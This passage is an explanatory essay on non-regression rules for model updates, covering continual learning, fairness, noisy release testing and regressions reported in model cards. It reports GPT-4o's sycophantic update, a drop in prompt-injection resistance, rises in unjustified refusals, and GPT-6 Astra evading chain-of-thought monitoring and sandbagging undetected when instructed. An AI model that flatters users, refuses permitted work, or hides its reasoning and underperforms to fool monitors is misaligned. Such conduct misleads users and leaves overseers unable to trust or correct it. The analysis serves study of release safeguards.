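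Li and colleagues tested optimistic training on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while standard primal-dual training ended with worse safety. The researchers chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the test shows that optimism helps when the settings are poor, but not whether a well-tuned standard run would have done as well. They also scored the final models with the same reward and cost models used in training, so neither human judges nor an independent model confirmed the improvement.

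## Must protecting old skills or particular groups stall learning?

Two fields have tested protective rules directly. In *continual learning*, a model learns a sequence of tasks and should keep the skills it already has. In fairness research, a model serves several groups of people, and improving it for one group should not make it worse for another.

### Old skills

A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, prevent this with a strict rule. Their method, GEM, stores some examples from every earlier task. While the network learns a new task, its loss on each earlier task's examples cannot rise but can fall, so old skills can still improve.

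GEM assumes that steps are small enough for the gradients to predict each change in loss. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples of task $k$, GEM solves

$$\min_v\; \tfrac12\|v-g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot g_k \ge 0 \;\text{ for every earlier task } k$$

This finds the update closest to $g$ that raises no old loss to first order. The solution has the form

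$$v = g + \sum_k \lambda_k g_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

with the $\lambda_k$ chosen to make $v$ as short as possible. As with MGDA, the search covers only one number per old task. The new task improves at the rate $g\cdot v = \|v\|^2$, so GEM stops only when the gradients cancel, at a Pareto stationary point.

Learning with GEM can still be very slow. In the earlier toy example with strongly conflicting gradients, if helpfulness is the new task and harmlessness the old one, GEM lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.04, a hundredth of the rate for an unprotected step.

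The problem was much less severe on real tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits at 20 different angles, one angle after another. The table shows its final average accuracy, in percent, and how much its accuracy on each task changed after it moved on.

| Training method | One pass: accuracy | One pass: later change | Five passes: accuracy | Five passes: later change |
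|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53 | −8 | 43 | −40 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 55 | −19 | 61 | −11 |
| GEM | 86 | +5 | 89 | −2 |
| All angles mixed together | 83 | – | 89 | – |

GEM did at least as well as a network trained on all the angles mixed together, and its performance on the old tasks had improved after one pass. The rule evidently did not stall learning here, although rotated digits have a lot in common, so there may have been little conflict between tasks.

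A better test of strictness is to loosen the rule and see whether learning improves. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces GEM's separate limits with a single limit on the average loss over all old tasks. A-GEM accepts a step that lowers the loss on one old task by 3 and raises it on another by 1, whereas GEM corrects it. A-GEM also needs only one comparison per step. It leaves the new task's gradient $g$ unchanged if $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on a random batch of stored examples. Otherwise it removes the part of $g$ that points against $g_{\text{ref}}$, as PCGrad does.

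Chaudhry and colleagues compared the methods on digits with scrambled pixels and on CIFAR, a set of small photographs. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in percentage points, from each task's best earlier accuracy.

| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: forgetting | Digits: seconds | Photos: accuracy | Photos: forgetting | Photos: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.9 | 51 | 186 | 42.9 | 25 | 105 |
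| GEM | 89.5 | 6 | 3,442 | 61.2 | 6 | 5,238 |
| A-GEM | 89.1 | 6 | 477 | 62.3 | 7 | 449 |
| Progressive networks | 93.5 | 0 | 510 | 59.2 | 0 | 409 |
| All tasks mixed together | 95.3 | – | – | 68.3 | – | – |

The difference between GEM and A-GEM is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Both score six or seven points below mixed training, but strictness probably isn't the reason, since A-GEM's rule is looser and it falls just as short. GEM kept learning even though it had to correct the gradient at almost every step once there were many tasks.

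The one sign that GEM starts more slowly than A-GEM is on the digits, where its accuracy on a new task averaged 23 percent over the first ten batches, compared with 29 percent for A-GEM. On the photographs the two were level. GEM's clearer disadvantage is that it takes longer to run. Chaudhry and colleagues write that A-GEM is about 100 times faster, but by their own timings it was seven times faster on the digits and twelve times faster on the photographs.

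Most of the extra protection from GEM's stricter rule applied only to the examples in memory. On those stored photographs, the worst-hit task lost 5 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. On new test photographs, it lost 14 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own tests, GEM's accuracy on photographs rose from 49 to 65 percent as the total memory grew from 200 examples to 5,120.

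### A dip when each new task begins

These scores all come from tests at the end of a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, instead tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then recovers at least in part. They call this the *stability gap*. Most of their experiments used experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into every batch.

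The table shows the lowest accuracy that each old task reached, averaged over tasks, in percent.

| Data | Tested after every update | Tested every 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, in 5 tasks | 73.0 | 91.3 |
| Objects in 4 visual styles | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| 100 kinds of object, in 20 tasks | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Accuracy on the digits fell temporarily by 18 points, a regression that occasional tests miss completely. With the 100 kinds of object, accuracy on old tasks fell to almost nothing, and much of the loss was permanent. Average forgetting was still 32 points at the end of training.

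The gap grows as tasks become less alike. When De Lange and colleagues rotated digits by 80 degrees between tasks instead of 10, final accuracy was 6.6 points lower, and the lowest accuracy during training was 25.1 points lower.

Their explanation is that protection is weakest when it is most needed. By the end of a task, its loss is close to a minimum and its gradient is nearly zero, so the new task's large gradient dominates the first few updates. The old loss has a sizeable gradient again only after these updates have done damage, and the network then relearns what it lost. Penalties for moving away from an earlier model have the same weakness, because their gradient is zero until the model has moved. This includes the KL penalty in language-model training whenever training starts from the reference model.

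GEM was meant to prevent such drops, but on the digits its drop was considerably larger than replay's. De Lange and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of it may be that any update satisfies GEM's condition when the old task's gradient is zero.

In the curved valley from earlier, for example, MGDA halts at (1, 0), where the second loss has a zero gradient. GEM treats the second loss as the old task and detects no conflict there, so it takes an ordinary step on the first loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, this step lands at (0.9, 0.1) and raises the second loss from 0 to 0.66. From then on, GEM detects the conflict and moves around the inside of the circle to (0, 1), where both losses are zero.

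In the one-parameter barrier model, the same procedure steps from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.3$, which also raises the second loss to 0.66, and then stops permanently. A first-order rule can therefore let a loss rise and then block the moves that would have made the rise worthwhile. In practice, GEM adds a small constant to each $\lambda_k$, which pushes old losses back down. De Lange and colleagues used this constant and still saw the dip. They also trained with momentum, which can make a corrected update harmful again.

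De Lange and colleagues did not test whether removing the dip improves the final model, and the indirect evidence on whether the network needs the dip to learn well is mixed. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the dip appears even when the network keeps training on all the old data, and even when every task comes from the same distribution. Tasks from the same distribution should hardly compete, so a trade-off between them can't explain the dip there. At least some of the dip looks like a side effect of how training restarts rather than something the network has to go through to learn.

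Progressive networks, which add new parameters for each task and leave the old ones unchanged, have no dip. They beat GEM by four points on the digits and lost to it by two on the photographs. But the extra parameters mean the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dip.

There is little evidence from language models. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) tracked models during further text-prediction training on medical material. Their scores on medical tasks fell at first and then rose, while their perplexity on medical articles, a measure of how badly they predict the text, improved steadily from the start. With general training material, scores on general tasks also fell and then recovered.

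The objective that got worse here was the one training was meant to improve. A strict rule on task scores would have stopped the run early, while the same rule on perplexity would have let it continue. The paper treats the dip as an inefficiency to reduce, which again suggests the final model doesn't depend on it.

### A model that can grow

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) presents an algorithm that enforces a near-strict non-regression rule for groups of people and provably does not stall progress. Outsiders are invited to find groups that a model serves badly. Each submission includes a function $g$ that picks out the group and a model $h$ that makes fewer errors on it. Requiring $h$ screens out complaints that nobody can fix, such as high error on blurry photographs.

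If $h$ really is better for the group, the update is simple:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the group} \\ f_t(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

People outside the group get the same predictions as before. If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of the population and its error falls by $\Delta$, overall error falls by $\mu\Delta$.

But groups overlap, so an update for one group can hurt another that an earlier update helped. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men each make up a quarter of the population. The table shows their error rates, in percent, through two updates and a repair.

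| Model | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | All women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Update for women | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Update for the young | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Repair for women | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 17.5 |

The update for young people lowers their error from 20 to 15 percent but raises women's error from 15 to 20 percent. The algorithm then checks whether any earlier model had a lower error for women. It finds one and goes back to using it for women, storing a pointer to that model instead of a copy. This repair happens to help young people too. If it had hurt them, the algorithm could have made another repair.

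The repairs must eventually end, because each one also lowers overall error. If error starts at $\ell_0$ and every accepted change must lower it by at least $\varepsilon$, there can be at most $\ell_0/\varepsilon$ changes, including repairs. In the example, with $\varepsilon$ at two percentage points, the limit is 15. When the algorithm estimates the gains from a sample, the general limit rises from $1/\varepsilon$ to $2/\varepsilon$.

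Small groups get much less protection. With high probability, the error of any group that has had an accepted update stays within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of its lowest level so far, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. If $\varepsilon$ is two points, that margin is 4 points for half the population and 100 points for a group of two percent, which is no protection. Groups that nobody has submitted have no guarantee either. In a test on income data from Oregon, error for Native Americans rose markedly after updates for young and middle-aged people, before anyone had submitted Native Americans as a group.

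The model can keep improving under the rule because it can grow. Each update adds a new piece and leaves the old ones intact, so improving the model for one group need not remove anything that another group relies on. With no limit on the pieces, a single model is best for everyone, the *Bayes optimal* model, which makes the best possible prediction for each input. Any worse model can be improved on some group. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that training a model of fixed form to protect its worst-served group does involve trade-offs, which become more severe as the number of groups grows.

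A single shared network lacks this feature because its parameters serve every group, so an update for Swahili speakers can change the answers English speakers get. A large network may have enough spare capacity for this to matter little, but that isn't guaranteed. Developers could get closer to the bias-bounty setting by sending different users to different models, but they would have to store and maintain them all. The laboratories that merge specialist models into one student do the opposite.

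The guarantee covers one kind of error across different inputs, so it applies much better to accuracy for each language or user group than to several objectives for the same answer. Routing can give old and young people different predictions, but it can't give a dangerous question an answer that is both fully informative and harmless. Even a model that grows without limit would therefore not resolve conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

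The algorithm is guaranteed to end either near the Bayes optimal model or at a model that participants find no way to improve, even though a better one may exist. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of bias bounty programmes, overstates this guarantee by describing the algorithm as certain to converge to the Bayes optimal model.

In a trial with 83 students, one of the best teams lowered error from 28.0 to 16.7 percent in 15 updates. The first two updates, one for men and one for women, brought it to 17.0 percent. Since those two groups cover everyone in the data, these updates together replaced the starting model. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated search did better than teams that relied on automation alone, so when error stops falling, the reason may partly be who is searching.

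The order of updates mattered somewhat. Using employment data from New York, Globus-Harris and colleagues introduced the same groups in two orders. Overall error ended up nearly the same, but error for individual groups differed by 0.8 to 6.5 points.

### Equal performance and the worst-served group

Many fairness methods require equal performance across groups instead of forbidding harm to any of them. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises *recall*, the share of true cases that the system finds. A gap may remain when further gains would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can close it by *levelling down*, which here means flagging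 fewer white patients, so that more of their cancers go unnoticed and no Black patient is better off.

Levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality requirement. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the model is unsure, and both groups contain such cases. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising one to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found levelling down in both. They also cite computer vision work by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the gap by lowering average recall for *every* group. Reports that give only the size of the gap do not show whether any group's results got worse.

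A no-harm rule on each group's recall would block levelling down. But if the rule also protects each group's accuracy, it would block the useful part of the correction too, because flagging more Black patients produces more false alarms and lowers the system's accuracy for them. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this change clearly worthwhile, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. Here strict protection does stall progress, and the remedy is to decide which errors matter most.

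One proposal is to use *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach a minimum level, for instance of recall. Making results worse for the better-served group does not help meet this requirement. In a test on census data, raising the minimum rate of favourable decisions lifted the women's rate until it matched the men's, after which both rose together. For the same gap between groups, this approach usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does. It is looser than a strict non-regression rule because a group may lose performance if that is necessary to help another.

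Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be a legitimate temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers might likewise hold back performance for a well-served group to give a company a commercial reason to fix the model for everyone. The benefit comes from the pressure this puts on other people, because lowering the group's score does not itself improve the model.

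*Worst-group training* is another alternative. It maximises the score of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_k\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_k(x,y)\,]$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this to language models. It presents an impossibility result for training on a single reward model when people's preferences differ, and instead uses several reward models that capture different preferences. *MPO* (2025) explains that the method prioritises whichever reward is currently lowest. This amounts to using a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights always set to be least favourable for the current policy.

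This rule never rewards making one group worse off just to equalise the groups. If the worst group's error is as low as possible, no group has a higher error than it would under any model that gives every group the same error. But worst-group training does allow results to get worse for groups that are doing better than the worst group. Suppose a screening system has a recall of 90 percent for one group and 70 percent for another, and only three new versions are available.

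| New recall | Equal performance | No group worse | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | passes | fails | unchanged |
| 90 and 78 | fails | passes | up 8 |
| 80 and 80 | passes | fails | up 10 |

Worst-group training results in scores of 80 and 80 rather than 90 and 78, so the better-served group loses ten points and the other group gains two. Whether that is fair depends on how much more the worst-off group's gains should count. A no-harm rule forbids the trade without settling that question.

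Worst-group training can also stall. If no model can do better for the lowest-scoring group, such as people with blurry photographs, improvements for everyone else no longer raise the training objective. A strict non-regression rule would allow all of those improvements. The two can be combined by using worst-group training to choose among the changes that harm nobody. In this example, that combination selects 90 and 78.

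## Can a no-regression rule work when scores are noisy?

In the screening example, each group's recall was a known number. In practice, a developer tests a finished model on a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. A developer who uses a strict non-regression rule as a release test has to decide from such scores whether any objective got worse.

### Ten scores and no real change

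Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on ten objectives, each measured by a separate test. Each score is as likely to come out lower as higher, so the chance that none of the ten comes out lower is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A rule that rejects an update when any score drops would reject almost all such harmless updates.

Real improvement helps less than one might hope. The table gives the improvement in *standard errors*. One standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference.

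| True gain on every objective, in standard errors | Chance that one score is not lower | Chance that none of ten is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 84% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

With a pass rate of 90 percent and 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 1.3 points. The new model would need to gain 2.7 points on each of the ten objectives to have a 79 percent chance of release. The rule can also pass a model with a real loss. If a model has lost 1.3 points on one objective and gained four on each of the other nine, it passes about one time in six.

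These figures assume that the errors on different objectives are independent. If the same answers supply several scores, the errors tend to be positively correlated, and the rule rejects fewer harmless updates. For an update that leaves all ten objectives unchanged, the chance that no measured score falls is 1 in 11 when every pair of measured changes has a correlation of 0.5, and 1 in 2 when the correlation is perfect.

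Comparing a new model with the best score on record makes the rule more likely to reject a model that is just as good, because the record score was probably lucky. Among $n$ equally good versions, the newest has only a 1 in $n$ chance of scoring highest, so the twentieth version would beat the record on a given objective 5 percent of the time. Developers can avoid this by retesting the old model alongside the new one.

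### Ruling out a fall of a stated size

One fix is to block only *statistically significant* falls, those too large to put down to chance. This removes most false alarms but misses many real losses. With 1,000 prompts per model and a 90 percent pass rate, a test at the 5 percent significance level detects a true fall of one percentage point only 18 percent of the time. The rule also rewards careless testing, since a team that tests fewer prompts will find fewer significant falls.

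A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new model. The team states a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest fall it will tolerate, and accepts the model only if the data rule out a larger one. If $\hat\delta$ is the measured change and SE its standard error, the model passes when

$$\hat\delta - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -\varepsilon$$

The factor 1.645 means that a model that has fallen by exactly $\varepsilon$ passes only 5 percent of the time. A small test now makes the new model less likely to pass, because it makes SE large. The held-out checks in offline reinforcement learning also put the burden of proof on the new policy.

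The cost is a large number of prompts. If the two models answer separate random samples and both have a true pass rate $p$, each needs

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2\;\frac{2p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The value 0.842 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning an unchanged model passes 80 percent of the time. For $p$ = 0.9 and a margin of one point, $n$ is about 11,100.

Testing both models on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better, and they add no noise to the difference in scores. The share of prompts on which the two models differ therefore replaces the term $2p(1-p)$. Two unrelated models with 90 percent pass rates would differ on 18 percent of prompts, but a model and its direct successor usually differ on fewer.

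| Margin | Separate prompts, per model | Shared prompts, if the models differ on 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,800 | 930 |
| 1 point | 11,100 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 points | 44,500 | 14,800 |

If a no-regression rule has a margin of zero and demands proof that a score has not fallen, an unchanged model passes 5 percent of the time, however many prompts the test uses. The only way to rule out every possible fall is to show a gain, so the rule requires every objective to improve measurably at every release.

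Protecting small groups takes a lot of data for the same reason. A group that writes two percent of the prompts needs its own 11,100 prompts, so a random sample of all traffic would have to contain more than half a million. Teams can instead deliberately collect prompts from that group.

### How Spotify combines many metrics

Companies that run websites and apps face this problem constantly. They try out changes in *A/B tests*, which give the new version to some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the music-streaming company Spotify uses. It recommends releasing a change only if

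1. at least one success metric has significantly improved,
2. every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test,
3. no metric is significantly worse, and
4. no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as whether the two groups of users have the intended sizes.

In their example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so a change cannot pass by shifting listening from podcasts to music.

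Guardrail tests don't need to be stricter when there are several of them, although that correction is common. If podcast listening has really fallen by the full margin, the change gets through only if the podcast test gives a wrong result, which has a 5 percent chance. Additional guardrails can only lower that chance. Success metrics do need the correction because success on any one of them is enough, so each extra metric adds another chance of a false success. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 5 percent among the success metrics.

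Guardrails create the opposite problem, since a good change has to pass all of them. With ten independent guardrails, each with 80 percent power, the chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or less than 11 percent. The remedy is to divide the acceptable failure rate for good changes, $\beta$, by the number of hurdles. With $G$ guardrails and the success requirement, each test may fail a good change at a rate of

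$$\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

For ten guardrails and $\beta$ = 20 percent, each test needs about 98 percent power. In the language-model example with a one-point margin, this raises the requirement from 11,100 separate prompts per guardrail to about 25,000, or from 3,700 shared prompts to about 8,400. The correction works for any correlation between metrics, but it requires more prompts than necessary when the metrics move together. If all ten guardrails were perfectly correlated, they would pass or fail together, and 80 percent power for each would be enough.

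The third condition brings back some of the strictness that the margins removed. In a very large experiment, a fall of 0.2 points can be statistically significant even though the data rule out a fall of one point. The change then passes the guardrail test but still fails the overall rule. Spotify applies this condition to all its success and guardrail metrics, so its rule comes closer to zero tolerance as experiments grow.

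These checks can also raise false alarms by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues fix a total false-alarm rate, divide it among the checks, and require more power from the main tests to compensate. In their simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, the formula requires about 97 percent power from each main test. If the total false-alarm rate exceeds $\beta$, the formula has no solution, and no sample size can guarantee the intended power.

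They also discuss using a weighted sum of the metrics instead, but staff may then not understand why the total moved.

### Margins that add up

Non-inferiority margins accumulate just as tolerances do. A margin of half a point per release allows a loss of ten points over twenty releases, unless every release must stay within half a point of the same fixed baseline.

Ten points is the worst case, because a model that has fallen by the full margin rarely passes. But a model that has fallen by half the margin passes about a third of the time in a test with 80 percent power. Repeated attempts add to the risk. If a team tests ten candidates on fresh prompts and each has fallen by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

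The model cards for Gemini Flash, Google DeepMind's faster and cheaper line of models, show how much the baseline matters. The company released four versions between May and September 2026. Their cards, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), compare each version with the previous one on automated tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Lower is better for every measure except tone.

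| Version | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 | +8.9 |
| 3.6 | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 | −3.31 |
| 3.7 | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 | −0.47 |
| 3.8 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Sum | −4.5 | −3.1 | +3.0 | +5.3 |

Each of the four versions got worse on at least one measure, so a zero-tolerance rule would have blocked them all. Unjustified refusals rose by about a point or less each time, for a total of three points. On multilingual safety, by contrast, version 3.8 was 5.4 points worse than its predecessor, but the sum of the changes across versions suggests that it was still about three points better than Gemini 3 Flash, the model before version 3.5.

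The sums are rough, since Google DeepMind keeps revising its tests and warns against comparing results across model cards. They also depend on the starting point. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model had cut unjustified refusals by 10.4 points compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the later increases reversed less than a third of that reduction.

Google DeepMind gives much the same reason each time for accepting the losses. Automated scores vary, so staff read the flagged answers, and they found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This suggests the losses weren't severe, but it doesn't show that nothing got worse. If the old model's flagged answers contained false alarms at the same rate, the number of real violations still rose. The cards also give no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether a change of 0.25 points is noise.

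Blocking these releases would also have held back improvements. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, version 3.7 scored 65.3 percent, up from 48.6 percent for version 3.6.

### Worse answers behind a better average

When both models answer the same prompts, their results can differ in two ways: gains, where only the new model is right, and the *negative flips* that Sheng and Lu counted, where only the old model is right. The score changes by the gains minus the negative flips. If 4 percent of prompts improve and 2 percent get worse, a pass rate of 90 percent rises to 92, but one in 45 previously correct answers is now wrong. A non-inferiority test on the average score would accept this model without detecting the flips.

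Some flips have nothing to do with the update. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. If it has a 90 percent chance of getting each prompt right, two runs of the same model will show 9 percent negative flips. To learn how many flips an update caused, developers should first measure how many occur between two runs of the old model.

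Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, tried to reduce negative flips in image classifiers. Ordinary distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one, including its mistakes. Their *focal distillation* gives more weight to the images that the old model classified correctly, so the new model can differ from it on the others. They found that using an ensemble of several networks as the old model reduced flips further without making the new model less accurate. This requires training several networks instead of one, and a company whose released model is a single network can no longer use it.

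*MUSCLE* (2024) presents a method from Apple that trains a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, for the new language model. On classification tasks, it reduced negative flips by 40 percent for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and by 39 percent for the update from Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5. Accuracy also rose by up to 7 percent in these updates. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which brought a much larger improvement, flips fell by only 1 to 5 percent.

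On mathematics problems, the method reduced flips by 29 percent for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. For the update from Phi 1 to its successor, it removed just 2 percent of the flips and lowered accuracy. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4 percent of the problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. The case for protecting individual answers is strongest when the old model was already good.

Reducing flips also makes release tests less noisy, because the models being compared disagree on fewer prompts. A team then needs fewer shared prompts to rule out a given fall in the average score.

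### A regression that nobody measured

Larger samples and better statistics help only with objectives that someone measures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

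The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So even if each change passes on its own, the combination may not.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the scores rather than the testers' impressions.

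OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A strict non-regression rule on the existing scores would have let this update through, or at least would not have blocked it for sycophancy. More A/B data might have made things worse. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the increase in sycophancy may itself have raised the approval scores, and a larger sample would only have made that apparent improvement more certain.

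OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. Relying on testers' judgement sacrifices some consistency, since two testers may disagree about what feels off, but it covers losses that no score measures yet.

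### Known regressions in released models

Developers also release models after measuring a regression. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) contains several examples. The "model alone" columns give results through Anthropic's API without added instructions. The other columns give results for the claude.ai app, which adds safety instructions. All figures are percentages.

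| Test | Fable 5, model alone | Fable 5.1, model alone | Fable 5, app | Fable 5.1, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 99.53 ± 0.08 |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Appropriate conduct in child-safety conversations | 88 ± 5 | 84 ± 6 | 98 ± 2 | 100 |

The fall in harmless responses is too large to be noise. For the model alone, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from 3.1 to 5.3 percent. Anthropic traces most of the gap between the new model and Claude Opus 5, its most recent release, to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic adds that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use.

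Its other argument is that the app's instructions largely remove the problem. In the app, the new model matches the old one on harmful requests and refuses fewer benign ones, so it would pass a non-inferiority test even with a small margin. Without those instructions, it would fail unless the margin were large. Developers who build on the API don't get the app's instructions, though Anthropic applies further safeguards in production that these tests leave out.

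The child-safety result shows why "no significant difference" is weak reassurance. Anthropic correctly notes that the fall from 88 to 84 percent is within the margin of error. But if the stated margins are 95 percent intervals, the true change could be from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 4. The model alone would therefore have failed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly describes a fall on a test of hateful image requests as not statistically significant.

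Whether Mythos 5.1 regressed on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour depends on the baseline. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

Percentage points can understate a loss when scores are close to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 99.8 percent on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, considers the 99.8 too high for a realistic test. If the score is the share of attacks the model resists, successful attacks became about 18 times as common, but a four-point margin would have allowed the drop. For rare but serious failures, a limit on the failure rate makes more sense.

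OpenAI accepted a different kind of loss with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in how easily developers can monitor the model. They do this partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it controls this text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI went ahead because the evidence came largely from such instructed evasion, and because Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools.

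The same document describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, but that claim covers only two objectives, handling harmful requests safely and not refusing harmless ones unnecessarily. If monitorability counts as a third objective, releasing Astra was a trade-off.

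## When is a temporary regression justified?

A company that releases a model with a known regression judges that the gains outweigh the losses. Economists have argued since the 1930s about when such a judgement is justified, because most tax reforms and trade agreements also hurt somebody.

### The price of a veto

A strict non-regression rule gives every objective a veto. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider vetoes from the position of a person choosing a rule for a group's future decisions. That person faces *external costs*, which come from other people's actions that they cannot control, and *decision-making costs*, which are the time and effort they spend taking part. External costs fall as a rule requires more people to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock put them at zero under unanimity, since nobody willingly accepts a harm they can block. Decision-making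 costs are lowest when one person decides for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock therefore treat unanimity and dictatorship as extremes, because each minimizes only one of the costs and the other must be weighed too.

Unanimity is difficult among people in large part because anyone can withhold consent to get a better deal. A training objective such as honesty can't bargain this way, so a strict non-regression constraint avoids that problem. The constraint still requires computation to find a step that harms no objective and prompts to show that it harms none, and it blocks some improvements. Buchanan and Tullock treat missed improvements as a loss like any other. If a model answers 2 percent of dangerous requests and the constraint blocks an update that would have halved that rate, users remain exposed to harm the update would have prevented, even though no score fell.

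People can get around a veto by paying the person who objects. This isn't possible with training objectives such as helpfulness and honesty. When an update improves helpfulness but reduces honesty, the nearest equivalent is further training that restores the lost honesty.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Cheaper grain helped most people and hurt landlords. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* describes the dispute this example set off. Roy Harrod argued that the country's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everybody affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no such comparison was necessary, because an economist need only show that the winners could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. Kaldor considered it a political question whether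 the landlords should actually be paid.

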